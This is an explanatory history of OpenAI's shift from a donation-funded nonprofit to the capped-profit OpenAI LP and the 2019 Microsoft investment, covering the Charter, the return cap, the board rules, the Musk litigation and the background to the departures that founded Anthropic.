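# OpenAI's move to commercial funding, 2019–2021, and the departures that founded Anthropic

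## OpenAI before 2019: its mission, its Charter and its need for money

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations. In March 2019 it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could pay investors a return up to an agreed limit. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year, and in 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text). At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's research, left with his sister Daniela Amodei and about a dozen colleagues. They founded Anthropic, which now competes with OpenAI.

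People often say that the OpenAI staff who cared most about safety lost a dispute over commercialization, which meant raising money from investors who expect returns and selling models to pay for research. That account may be right, but judging it requires knowing what OpenAI had promised before it had investors, why it wanted so much money, and who the people in the dispute were.

### A nonprofit on pledges

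In its founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) said it would advance AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It reasoned that human-level AI might do enormous good or enormous damage, that nobody could predict when it would come, and that when it did, a leading laboratory should be able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. A charity seemed the right form because it has no shareholders to satisfy.

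The co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, became research director. Musk later testified that the founders intended OpenAI to be a "counterpoint" to Google's laboratory DeepMind, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

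The announcement put the funders' commitments at $1 billion, a figure chosen partly to impress. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wrote to them that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI published the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), where it reports receiving less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that the nonprofit's early assets also included a $10 million loan from Altman.

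For a small laboratory this was plenty. Tax-return data on the site Siviq show total expenses of $11.2 million in 2016.

### Why donations stopped being enough

The founders changed their minds about money in 2017 because of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Sutskever explained the change in a June 2017 email, written while OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2 and later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that a large cluster of machines had once let a laboratory run more experiments but not much bigger ones, so a university group could still compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to use hundreds of processors on one job. An experiment a hundred times larger now took about the same time, and the smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had grown ten- to a hundredfold.

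A month later Sutskever said OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He said spending on hardware would then have to rise exponentially each year, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough to build human-level AI. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and his OpenAI colleague Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute*, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That was a 300,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years, the usual statement of Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

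The evidence is mixed on how urgently OpenAI needed money. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Altman testified in 2026 that this left OpenAI running on "a shoestring"; it then raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Yet in a November 2017 note, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman estimated that OpenAI could need at most $150 million for 2018 and added that more money would not speed up the work at that point. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Donors could apparently keep OpenAI running at its 2018 size but could not fund the laboratory its leaders expected to need, and the search for capital rested on that forecast. Someone who doubted the forecast, or who thought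 OpenAI need not be the one to build the largest systems, could reasonably see commercialization as a choice rather than a necessity.

### The for-profit that Musk wanted to run

Most of the published record of the 2017 talks consists of emails and notes that OpenAI released while Musk was suing it. The selection favours OpenAI, though the documents are specific and some are unflattering to its leaders.

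In July 2017 Brockman recorded that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might not be any longer, and that Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Six weeks of negotiations followed in late summer. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive and initial control of the board. In September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the new structure, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

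On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever backed away from the proposed structure, writing to Musk that it offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same letter they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their own decisions. Musk answered that day that they could either do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would provide no more money until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

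Musk next proposed to fold OpenAI into Tesla, and the others refused. They considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency but dropped the idea. At the end of January 2018 Musk told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left the board.

Musk says the others misled him. He testified that he gave more than $10 million in further donations after receiving assurances that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, according to The Verge's *After I received these reassurances* (2026). Brockman's notes lend this some support. In November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever could not call themselves committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" ("B-corp" was the group's shorthand for a public benefit corporation). OpenAI replies that the two men never accepted Musk's terms and so never gave the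 commitment. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

All four men had considered a for-profit OpenAI by the autumn of 2017, three years before the Anthropic group left. The talks broke down over who would control it.

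### The Charter

In April 2018, two months after Musk's exit, OpenAI published its Charter, a one-page statement of principles. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", an economic test that leaves aside whether a machine thinks or understands.

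The Charter then states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in another's interest, like the one company directors ordinarily owe to a company and its shareholders. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", and promised to act to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. The Charter contains no promise to remain a nonprofit, although Brockman had told Musk in January that OpenAI should "try our best" to remain one, as part of keeping the moral high ground.

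"Safety" at OpenAI covered several worries. One was that a powerful system might pursue something its makers never intended; researchers call the work of preventing this "alignment". Another was deliberate misuse. A third, raised in the September 2017 letter to Musk, was that one person might end up controlling AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to promoting the adoption of that research by others. It also warns that laboratories racing each other in the late stages of AGI development could have no time for precautions.

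The Charter addresses racing with an assist clause, which press reports call "merge and assist". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

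The promise to step aside is unusual for a laboratory and hard to enforce. The Charter doesn't specify who would judge whether a rival shares OpenAI's values or how close it is to building AGI, and it gives the two-year test only as an example of a trigger. OpenAI's 2026 restatement of its principles leaves out the promise, according to a report on index.vn.

But the Charter also says that to have any influence over AGI, OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of what AI can do, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It gives no rule for weighing this passage against its paragraphs on safety. In the later argument, people at OpenAI who wanted to raise billions for compute could cite this passage, while colleagues who wanted to hold back a model or slow a race could cite the paragraphs on safety.

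### The people

In early 2018, with Musk gone, Altman filled the leadership void, according to Keach Hagey's *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article that draws on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Brockman and Sutskever stayed on, Sutskever as chief scientist.

Dario Amodei had trained as a biophysicist and worked on AI at Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI in mid-2016. He started a safety team there and became research director, then vice president of research. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024 that he and Sutskever probably set the research direction. By early 2018 he already had grievances over dismissals in 2017 and over an idea of selling AGI to governments.

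Daniela Amodei came from Stripe, where Brockman had once been her boss, and she had introduced him to her brother. At OpenAI she managed engineers, recruiting and some of the technical teams, including the language team. Jack Clark covered technology for Bloomberg until 2016, when he left journalism for AI. He worked on policy at OpenAI.

Holden Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a programme on risks from advanced AI. In its March 2017 grant page, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. The annual $10 million nearly equalled OpenAI's total spending in 2016. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who would oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the case for the grant depended on this partnership. It also disclosed that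 Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario. According to Hagey, the couple married in the year before she joined OpenAI.

So the director with special responsibility for safety was married to one senior manager and was the brother-in-law of the head of research. The Amodeis started as insiders, with a close family tie to the board.

### Why the safety team built bigger models

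At OpenAI, the people working on safety and the people making models larger were to a large extent the same. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, one of them recalls that the work on scaling, the study of how models improve as they grow, took place within the safety team.

The founders give several reasons. Forecasts of AI progress would help persuade others to take the subject, and hence its dangers, seriously. Some people at the time also feared that a powerful AI might fail to understand human values or even be unable to communicate with people, and a model that learned from human language would have to absorb much of what people leave unspoken. Finally, the group wanted to train models with human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give answers more like the ones they prefer. Early language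 models were not capable enough for this to work, so the group needed larger ones. This programme produced GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020).

In a 2023 Fortune interview, Dario Amodei summed up the group's outlook as two beliefs. The first was that models would keep improving, almost without end, as they received more compute. The second was that compute alone would not give a model its values, so alignment work was also needed.

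These recollections come from people who now run a company that sells large models and who have every reason to remember scaling as a form of safety work. Older documents partly support their account. Belief in scale was widespread at OpenAI, and Sutskever expressed it often in his 2017 emails. People outside the Amodeis' circle also worried about safety. Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". By their own account, the Amodeis and their circle differed from their colleagues in how strongly they held the two beliefs together.

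The obvious drawback of this position is that safety researchers will build the most capable models for their research, and others can then put those models to use. The same group acknowledged this after leaving OpenAI, in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes a "difficult trade-off" in which safety-motivated work might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The trade-off soon became concrete at OpenAI, when the model that Dario Amodei's team built became the company's first major commercial product.

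### What "losing out" could mean

Did the safety-minded staff lose out to commercialization? "Safety-minded staff" has to mean employees on any team who gave high priority to preventing severe harm from advanced AI, since counting only the safety team would miss many of them. "Losing out" can mean three different things.

These employees may have opposed the terms on which OpenAI's leaders took investment, signed a contract or released a model, and been overruled. An objection made and overruled at the time would be stronger evidence of this than a later statement of unease.

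They may have lost posts and resources, with titles, staff or compute going to people who cared more about products. This is easier to check than whether decisions went against them, and either could have happened without the other, since a researcher can be promoted to vice president and still fail to change a contract.

Or the Anthropic group may have left because of such losses. But people also leave because they distrust a colleague, feel that others have taken credit for their work, or want to run a company themselves. Hagey reports quarrels over power and credit as well as concerns about safety. Calling the departure a defeat by commercialization would require evidence that a commercial decision, or a resulting loss of standing, drove the group out.

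## How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI had written in its Charter that it expected to need substantial resources. Eleven months later, on 11 March 2019, it announced OpenAI LP, a new company that could raise them. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while serving its mission. Most of the staff moved to OpenAI LP, which employed about 100 people in capabilities, safety and policy. The original charity, now called OpenAI Nonprofit, governed the new company and kept some educational programmes and policy initiatives.

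### A partnership under a charity

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership run by its general partner, OpenAI Nonprofit. The investors and employees were limited partners, who contributed money or work in return for a claim on future profits but did not run the company. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on OpenAI's board.

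OpenAI LP's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and the paperwork opened with a warning in a big purple box. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, investors agreed that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. They also accepted that the company might never make one and could put all its cash back into research without owing them anything.

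An investor who lost money because the board held back a model would therefore have had little ground for complaint. But these terms could not make the board cautious, and directors who wanted to move fast could also cite the Charter.

### The board rules

The eight directors of OpenAI Nonprofit controlled OpenAI LP. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other five were outsiders, including Hoffman, Karnofsky, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The identity of the fifth outsider is unclear. OpenAI's page lists Shivon Zilis, but TechCrunch and Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) both listed Sue Yoon that month.

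OpenAI set two rules to keep money from swaying these directors. Only a minority could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, which on a board of eight meant no more than three. Only directors without a stake could vote when the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including on any decision to pay investors or employees.

If three directors held stakes and the board had to decide whether to pay investors or spend the money on safety research, only the other five would vote. If a simple majority was enough, three directors with no stake could turn the investors down, leaving them with less power than most start-ups give their backers.

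The rules had gaps, though. Someone has to recognise a conflict before the voting rule applies, and OpenAI did not explain who would do so. Directors might disagree, for example, about whether releasing a model involved a conflict or was ordinary business. OpenAI also did not explain whether indirect interests counted. Hoffman's foundation had invested, and Karnofsky's wife worked at OpenAI while it was offering employees equity. A director with no stake might also defer to the chief executive.

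OpenAI described itself as committed "legally and personally" to its mission, but wrote that it might update the company's structure as the world changed. The cap and the board rules were meant to serve that mission, and the people in charge could replace them.

### The return cap

The cap limited what the company could pay each investor. It did not limit how much profit OpenAI LP could make. OpenAI negotiated a multiple with each limited partner in advance, and for the first round of investors it was 100 times the sum invested. In simplified form, the rule was:

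*payout to the investor = the smaller of (s × D) and (m × I)*

Here *s* is the investor's share of distributions, *D* is the total the company distributes over the years, *m* is the cap multiple and *I* is the amount invested. If *s × D* is more than *m × I*, the difference goes to OpenAI Nonprofit.

For example, an investor who put in $10 million with a cap of 100 times the investment could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of distributions totaled $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If the share totaled $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

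Such a cap matters only if the company's value grows at least a hundredfold. Someone who invests *I* when the company is worth *V* owns a fraction *I/V* of it, so the stake is worth 100 times *I* when the company is worth 100 times *V*. If OpenAI LP had been worth $3 billion when the first investors came in, they would have reached their cap when it was worth $300 billion. Dilution, the shrinking of early investors' fractions as later ones buy in, would raise that threshold.

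During OpenAI LP's first years, an investor whose returns were capped at 100 times their investment wanted much the same from the company as any other investor would. The cap therefore did little to relieve commercial pressure in that period. The board's control was the only part of the structure that might have held it back.

OpenAI designed the cap because it expected that, if it succeeded, it would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Altman said that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that anyone could ever reach, and that it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have that. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the remark and dates it to 2020.

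*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, uses assumptions from the economist Anton Korinek about the value of AGI to estimate OpenAI's value at $30.9 trillion. With the caps in place, Microsoft would have received less than one percent of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority.

### How people received it

Much of the early criticism concerned the size of the cap. TechCrunch worked through the same $10 million example and reported that some people thought the structure was "limited" in name only. It suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals. It also recalled OpenAI's founding promise to work free of any need for financial return. TechCrunch argued that this need would now influence the company's decisions, and asked how OpenAI still differed from the large corporations with which it had contrasted itself.

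Nonprofit Quarterly mocked the board rules by proposing the term "partial inurement" for a board on which only some directors could profit. American tax law forbids inurement, in which a charity's earnings end up with its insiders. The term is legally loose, since directors would hold their stakes in the partnership and not in the charity, but people who governed the charity could still become rich from a company it had set up. Brockman, who chaired the board in 2019, revealed in court seven years later that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

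The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan was more sympathetic. *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, a post Irpan wrote the day after the announcement and published the following year, argued that OpenAI's conduct made sense for people who believed that AGI might arrive soon through a lot of compute and a few new ideas. They would need money for hardware and talent, so they would have to give investors a reason to provide it. The cap and the nonprofit board would then be attempts to reduce the risk of losing sight of the mission.

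Irpan thought that the two sides were arguing past each other. Defenders kept explaining OpenAI's reasoning to critics who already understood it. The critics doubted that OpenAI believed its own reasoning and suspected it was a front for staying solvent. Irpan did not share OpenAI's expectations and put the chance of AGI by 2045 at only 10%, but he accepted that reasonable people did share them and that many of those people worked at OpenAI. If they were wrong, he thought, investors would lose money and some interesting research would get done.

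The 2017 emails, which became public later, support Irpan's reading, because Sutskever was already making the same case for compute in private. But Brockman and Sutskever's admission to Musk about financial returns suggests that the critics were partly right.

Irpan also passed on a worry about what would stop OpenAI from moving further towards an ordinary for-profit, for example by raising the cap on returns from 100 times the investment to 1,000.

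There is little sign that safety-minded staff publicly opposed the change. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that OpenAI had been discussing it with everyone involved for more than a year. If so, the discussions began before the Charter came out. Irpan saw current and former employees describe a lot of internal debate and cautiously support the plan, though he warned that those who chose to speak were not a fair sample.

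### Karnofsky's vote

One objection did reach the board, from Karnofsky, the director with special responsibility for safety. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described it in a 2026 New Yorker article, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*.

According to their account, Karnofsky argued during the conversion that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit, and said, "I can't do that in good faith." Notes from the time record him voting against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the new structure was legitimate. The official record shows an abstention, apparently entered without his consent. OpenAI disputes this, and told the journalists that several employees remember Karnofsky abstaining. It also supplied the minutes, which list an abstention.

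The minutes are not enough to settle the dispute, because someone allegedly recorded the wrong vote in them. The employees' memories are separate evidence, but they come to us through the accused company. Notes made at the time are usually more reliable than memories several years old, but the note-taker is not named in the account as Mowshowitz quotes it. In both versions, Karnofsky did not vote for the new structure, and the board adopted it anyway.

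He reportedly complained about the price at which OpenAI Nonprofit was transferring assets to OpenAI LP. In return, the nonprofit received a capped stake and the residual, which was everything left after all the capped claims had been paid. OpenAI says the capped stake matched the assets' fair market value, according to an independent valuation that the board had requested. If the valuation was too low, the nonprofit's capped stake was too small. That would have cost the nonprofit most if OpenAI became moderately successful, because if profits were immense, the residual would be worth far more than the stake.

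The episode is therefore some evidence that a safety-minded director opposed the terms of commercialization and lost. It is weaker evidence of a dispute about safety, because a director could think a for-profit arm was necessary, and even good for safety, and still want the charity to get a better price.

### How the cap ended

OpenAI had expected later investors to accept lower caps, and at first they apparently did. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the post appeared.

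Raising the cap by 20% a year is a large concession because the increases compound. The cap would double in just under four years, and a cap of 100 would pass 1,000 after thirteen increases. A 20% annual return is very good for an investment, and an investor below the cap whose stake grew more slowly than that from then on would never reach it.

In December 2024 OpenAI publicly confirmed for the first time that it planned to change the structure, as Fortune (2024) reported. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped the idea of ending the nonprofit's control but went ahead with removing the cap. Altman explained in a letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), that capped profits had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies".

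The more practical reason OpenAI's lawyers gave California was that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them traditional, easily understood equity, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change. The structure was awkward, with employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft all holding rights to different cash flows from the company's future profits (Levine, 2025, *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*).

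Critics found these reasons hard to believe. Obsolete pointed out that the caps mattered only if OpenAI did extremely well, so investors were unlikely to fight to remove them unless they saw a real chance of reaching them. Luigi Zingales, an economist quoted in Obsolete, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment does not really limit a company's ability to raise money. His argument is persuasive for the first investors, but less so for those who invested at single-digit caps. A company needs to grow only ninefold to reach a cap of nine times, and an investor might well refuse such terms for a risky company.

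OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. It exchanged the old claims on profits for ordinary stock in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

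These figures imply a total value of about $500 billion. If OpenAI LP had been worth $3 billion at the start, the first investors would already have passed their cap, before accounting for dilution.

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose all the capped claims had added up to $1 trillion, ignoring the nonprofit's own capped stake. If OpenAI's total value to its owners is $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rule, while its current 26% stake would be worth $130 billion. If the total is $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion, while the 26% stake would be worth $1.3 trillion. The two arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount when the total is about 1.35 times the sum of the caps. The warrant narrows the gap at high valuations but doesn't close it. Obsolete cites a report that the warrant could bring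 the foundation shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a $5 trillion valuation.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), stressed that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. This is true, but it reverses the original bargain, in which the nonprofit would gain most if OpenAI succeeded beyond anything investors normally see. Brockman had written that in that case "all but a fraction" of the value would return to the world.

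The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. Obsolete reports that the attorneys general also obtained a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. But the same people sit on both boards, with one exception, and on other matters the directors may now weigh shareholders' interests as well. The answer to Irpan's question about the figure of 100, six and a half years later, was that nothing in the 2019 structure prevented the board from abolishing the cap altogether. The attorneys general could have gone to court over it but chose not to.

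### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit was the remaining threat to the new arrangement. He wanted the court to undo the 2025 conversion, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and award as much as $134 billion to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Goldman puts the sum at $150 billion.

Musk told the court that OpenAI would not have broken its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. When OpenAI's lawyer raised this again, Musk replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," as reported in Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). TechCrunch had made a similar complaint in 2019, and the trial did not resolve the issue.

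After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. He had sued in 2024, five years after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided a breach of charitable trust.

On the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). They did not decide whether the founders had created a charitable trust, whether the 2019 restructuring breached it, or whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

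## What Microsoft's 2019 investment bought

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI's structure was legal, but it made hundreds of internal documents public. Many concern the $1 billion that Microsoft agreed on 22 July 2019 to invest, four months after OpenAI created OpenAI LP. Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to support his case, so they probably show Microsoft's power over OpenAI at its greatest. They still contain much that the two companies kept quiet at the time.

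In its July announcement, OpenAI (2019) said Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and the two companies would develop new supercomputers within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for commercializing them. Microsoft's press release (2019) described much the same terms. Neither company disclosed the size of Microsoft's stake, the cap on its return or its power to block certain decisions.

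OpenAI wrote that it chose licensing because building a product, the most obvious way to cover its costs, "would mean changing our focus".

### Why Microsoft wanted the deal

Microsoft had turned OpenAI down two years earlier. In August 2017 one of its cloud executives told the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the computing OpenAI wanted for its Dota 2 project was so expensive that it was "a non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google. GeekWire, a technology news site, found the exchange in court documents. By early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (graphics processors).

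In March 2018 Scott heard that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm. He wondered in an email whether its big donors knew, since he could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers emphasized this email. Scott testified that he was only asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue such plans, and that he was thinking of one donor, his friend Reid Hoffman, according to GeekWire. Later that year he learned that Hoffman himself was investing in the new company.

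Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board as well as OpenAI's. In a 2022 message, Altman called him "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done". OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rule dealt with directors who held a stake in the partnership, and it is unclear whether it covered a director who also sat on the board of the partnership's largest investor.

Microsoft's executives changed their minds because of Google's progress. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models. That month he and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment. Scott argued that Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to build its own programme quickly. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure so that Microsoft could learn from a customer's needs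 what machines to build. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to do the work itself, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's research on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

### A billion dollars, and a cap of twenty times

The most detailed account of the financial terms comes from a filing by Musk's lawyers, which the journalist Alex Heath quotes at length in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. According to the filing, Microsoft received a convertible limited partnership interest, a stake that its holder can exchange for another form of ownership. Its return was capped at $20 billion, or 20 times its investment, compared with 100 times for the first investors. A heading in Heath's column gives Microsoft's cap as $500 billion, but that number comes from what Scott told Nadella in November 2018, before the deal.

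The filing also says OpenAI left the cap out of its announcement at Microsoft's request. OpenAI declined to disclose the cap when Fortune asked about it that week (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*).

Hood pointed out to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, presumably by market value, and wrote that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure than from any capped return.

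The cap on investors' returns applied to Microsoft's stake in OpenAI LP, but not to what Microsoft could earn by selling OpenAI computing. An ordinary investor who had reached the cap would have had little financial reason to want OpenAI to grow further. Microsoft would still have had a reason, because a larger OpenAI would buy more computing.

It also meant that Microsoft could get part of its billion back. Kahn noted at the time that some of the cash might return as cloud purchases. If OpenAI spent $600 million of it on Azure, for example, Microsoft would recover $600 million as revenue, pay the cost of running the machines, and keep its whole stake. Because Microsoft was the exclusive supplier, it would receive everything OpenAI spent on outside cloud computing, so the amount returned was limited mainly by OpenAI's spending on salaries and other things. The companies have not published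 how much of the first billion went back this way, or whether the contract required a minimum.

The form of the payment is also somewhat unclear. Kahn described a cash investment, but Blockport's *Nadella*, a weaker source, reports that Nadella testified that the 2019 agreement began with about $1 billion in cloud services. The accounts are compatible if Nadella meant that OpenAI used the cash to buy services. If he meant credits, OpenAI had less freedom than the announcement suggested, because it could not have paid researchers with them.

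Microsoft's board had approved $2 billion. According to Musk's lawyers, the company invested only half because it hoped a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The quoted words appear to come from a Microsoft document, but the surrounding words are the lawyers' own. GeekWire describes the second billion as an option in the deal.

If the lawyers are right, the possibility that Microsoft would refuse further investment put more pressure on OpenAI than the money it paid. OpenAI LP's terms gave Microsoft little basis to object if OpenAI withheld a model, but Microsoft could decline to invest again, and OpenAI expected to need billions more. OpenAI faced similar pressure in 2022, when Altman told employees that it had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, according to notes that Mira Murati, then a vice president, made at the time.

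### One supplier

Before 2019, OpenAI had moved between cloud companies. It left Amazon for Microsoft in 2016, after Altman negotiated $50 million of donated computing over three years, and then took its Dota 2 work to Google. The 2019 deal ended OpenAI's freedom to switch providers. Within six months, OpenAI and Microsoft had built their first AI supercomputer together, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

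Microsoft came to depend on OpenAI too. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce machines from its own AI teams. He called the investment a "one-way door", according to GeekWire's account of his testimony.

Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing encouraged OpenAI to plan around very large bills, which it would have to pay whether or not a model earned money. This would make withholding a model more expensive, though the exclusivity did not oblige OpenAI to release anything. It would also complicate a merger. If OpenAI merged with a laboratory inside Google, for instance, it could not simply move its work onto that laboratory's machines while Microsoft held exclusive rights.

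### What OpenAI had promised to license

Two days after the announcement, Kahn published Brockman's answer to the worry that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI made. "OpenAI has the option but not the obligation to license any given technology," Brockman wrote. He said licensing was meant to pay for building AGI, and OpenAI would refuse to license a technology if doing so went against its mission.

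In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that safety staff later found that the promises to Microsoft were larger than they had understood. In the chapter *Gods and Demons*, she writes that Dario Amodei considered some of Altman's behaviour immoral and possibly dangerous to humanity, including his "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal". Amodei also thought that Altman told people what they wanted to hear to win their agreement, and that they discovered this too late.

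Brockman has some support from Musk's lawyers, who described the 2019 licence as covering a single OpenAI model, although they had every reason to make the deal look sweeping. They contrasted it with the terms of March 2021, when Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more, with returns capped at six times the investment, and gained the right to commercialize any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, except AGI. The companies did not disclose that investment until January 2023. The 2021 investment came after the Anthropic group had left, so it cannot explain their departure, and its much broader licence is easily mistaken for the 2019 one.

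Brockman's statement does not contradict Hao's report either, because he was describing OpenAI's freedom before it licensed something. In October 2020, after the GPT-3 licence, Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of the model for its own products but that "we still get to retain autonomy to release our work ourselves". The message appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. The freedom to release a model does not in itself include the power to stop a partner using it. If OpenAI discovered a serious danger in a model after handing over a copy, it could close its own service, but the contract would determine whether it could make Microsoft do the same.

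A researcher who heard that licensing was optional might easily have assumed that OpenAI could also change its mind. Staff could therefore have felt misled even if no one had told them anything false, though Altman may also have described the terms inaccurately. Determining which happened would require the text of the licence and a record of what he told staff, neither of which is public.

### Leaving AGI out

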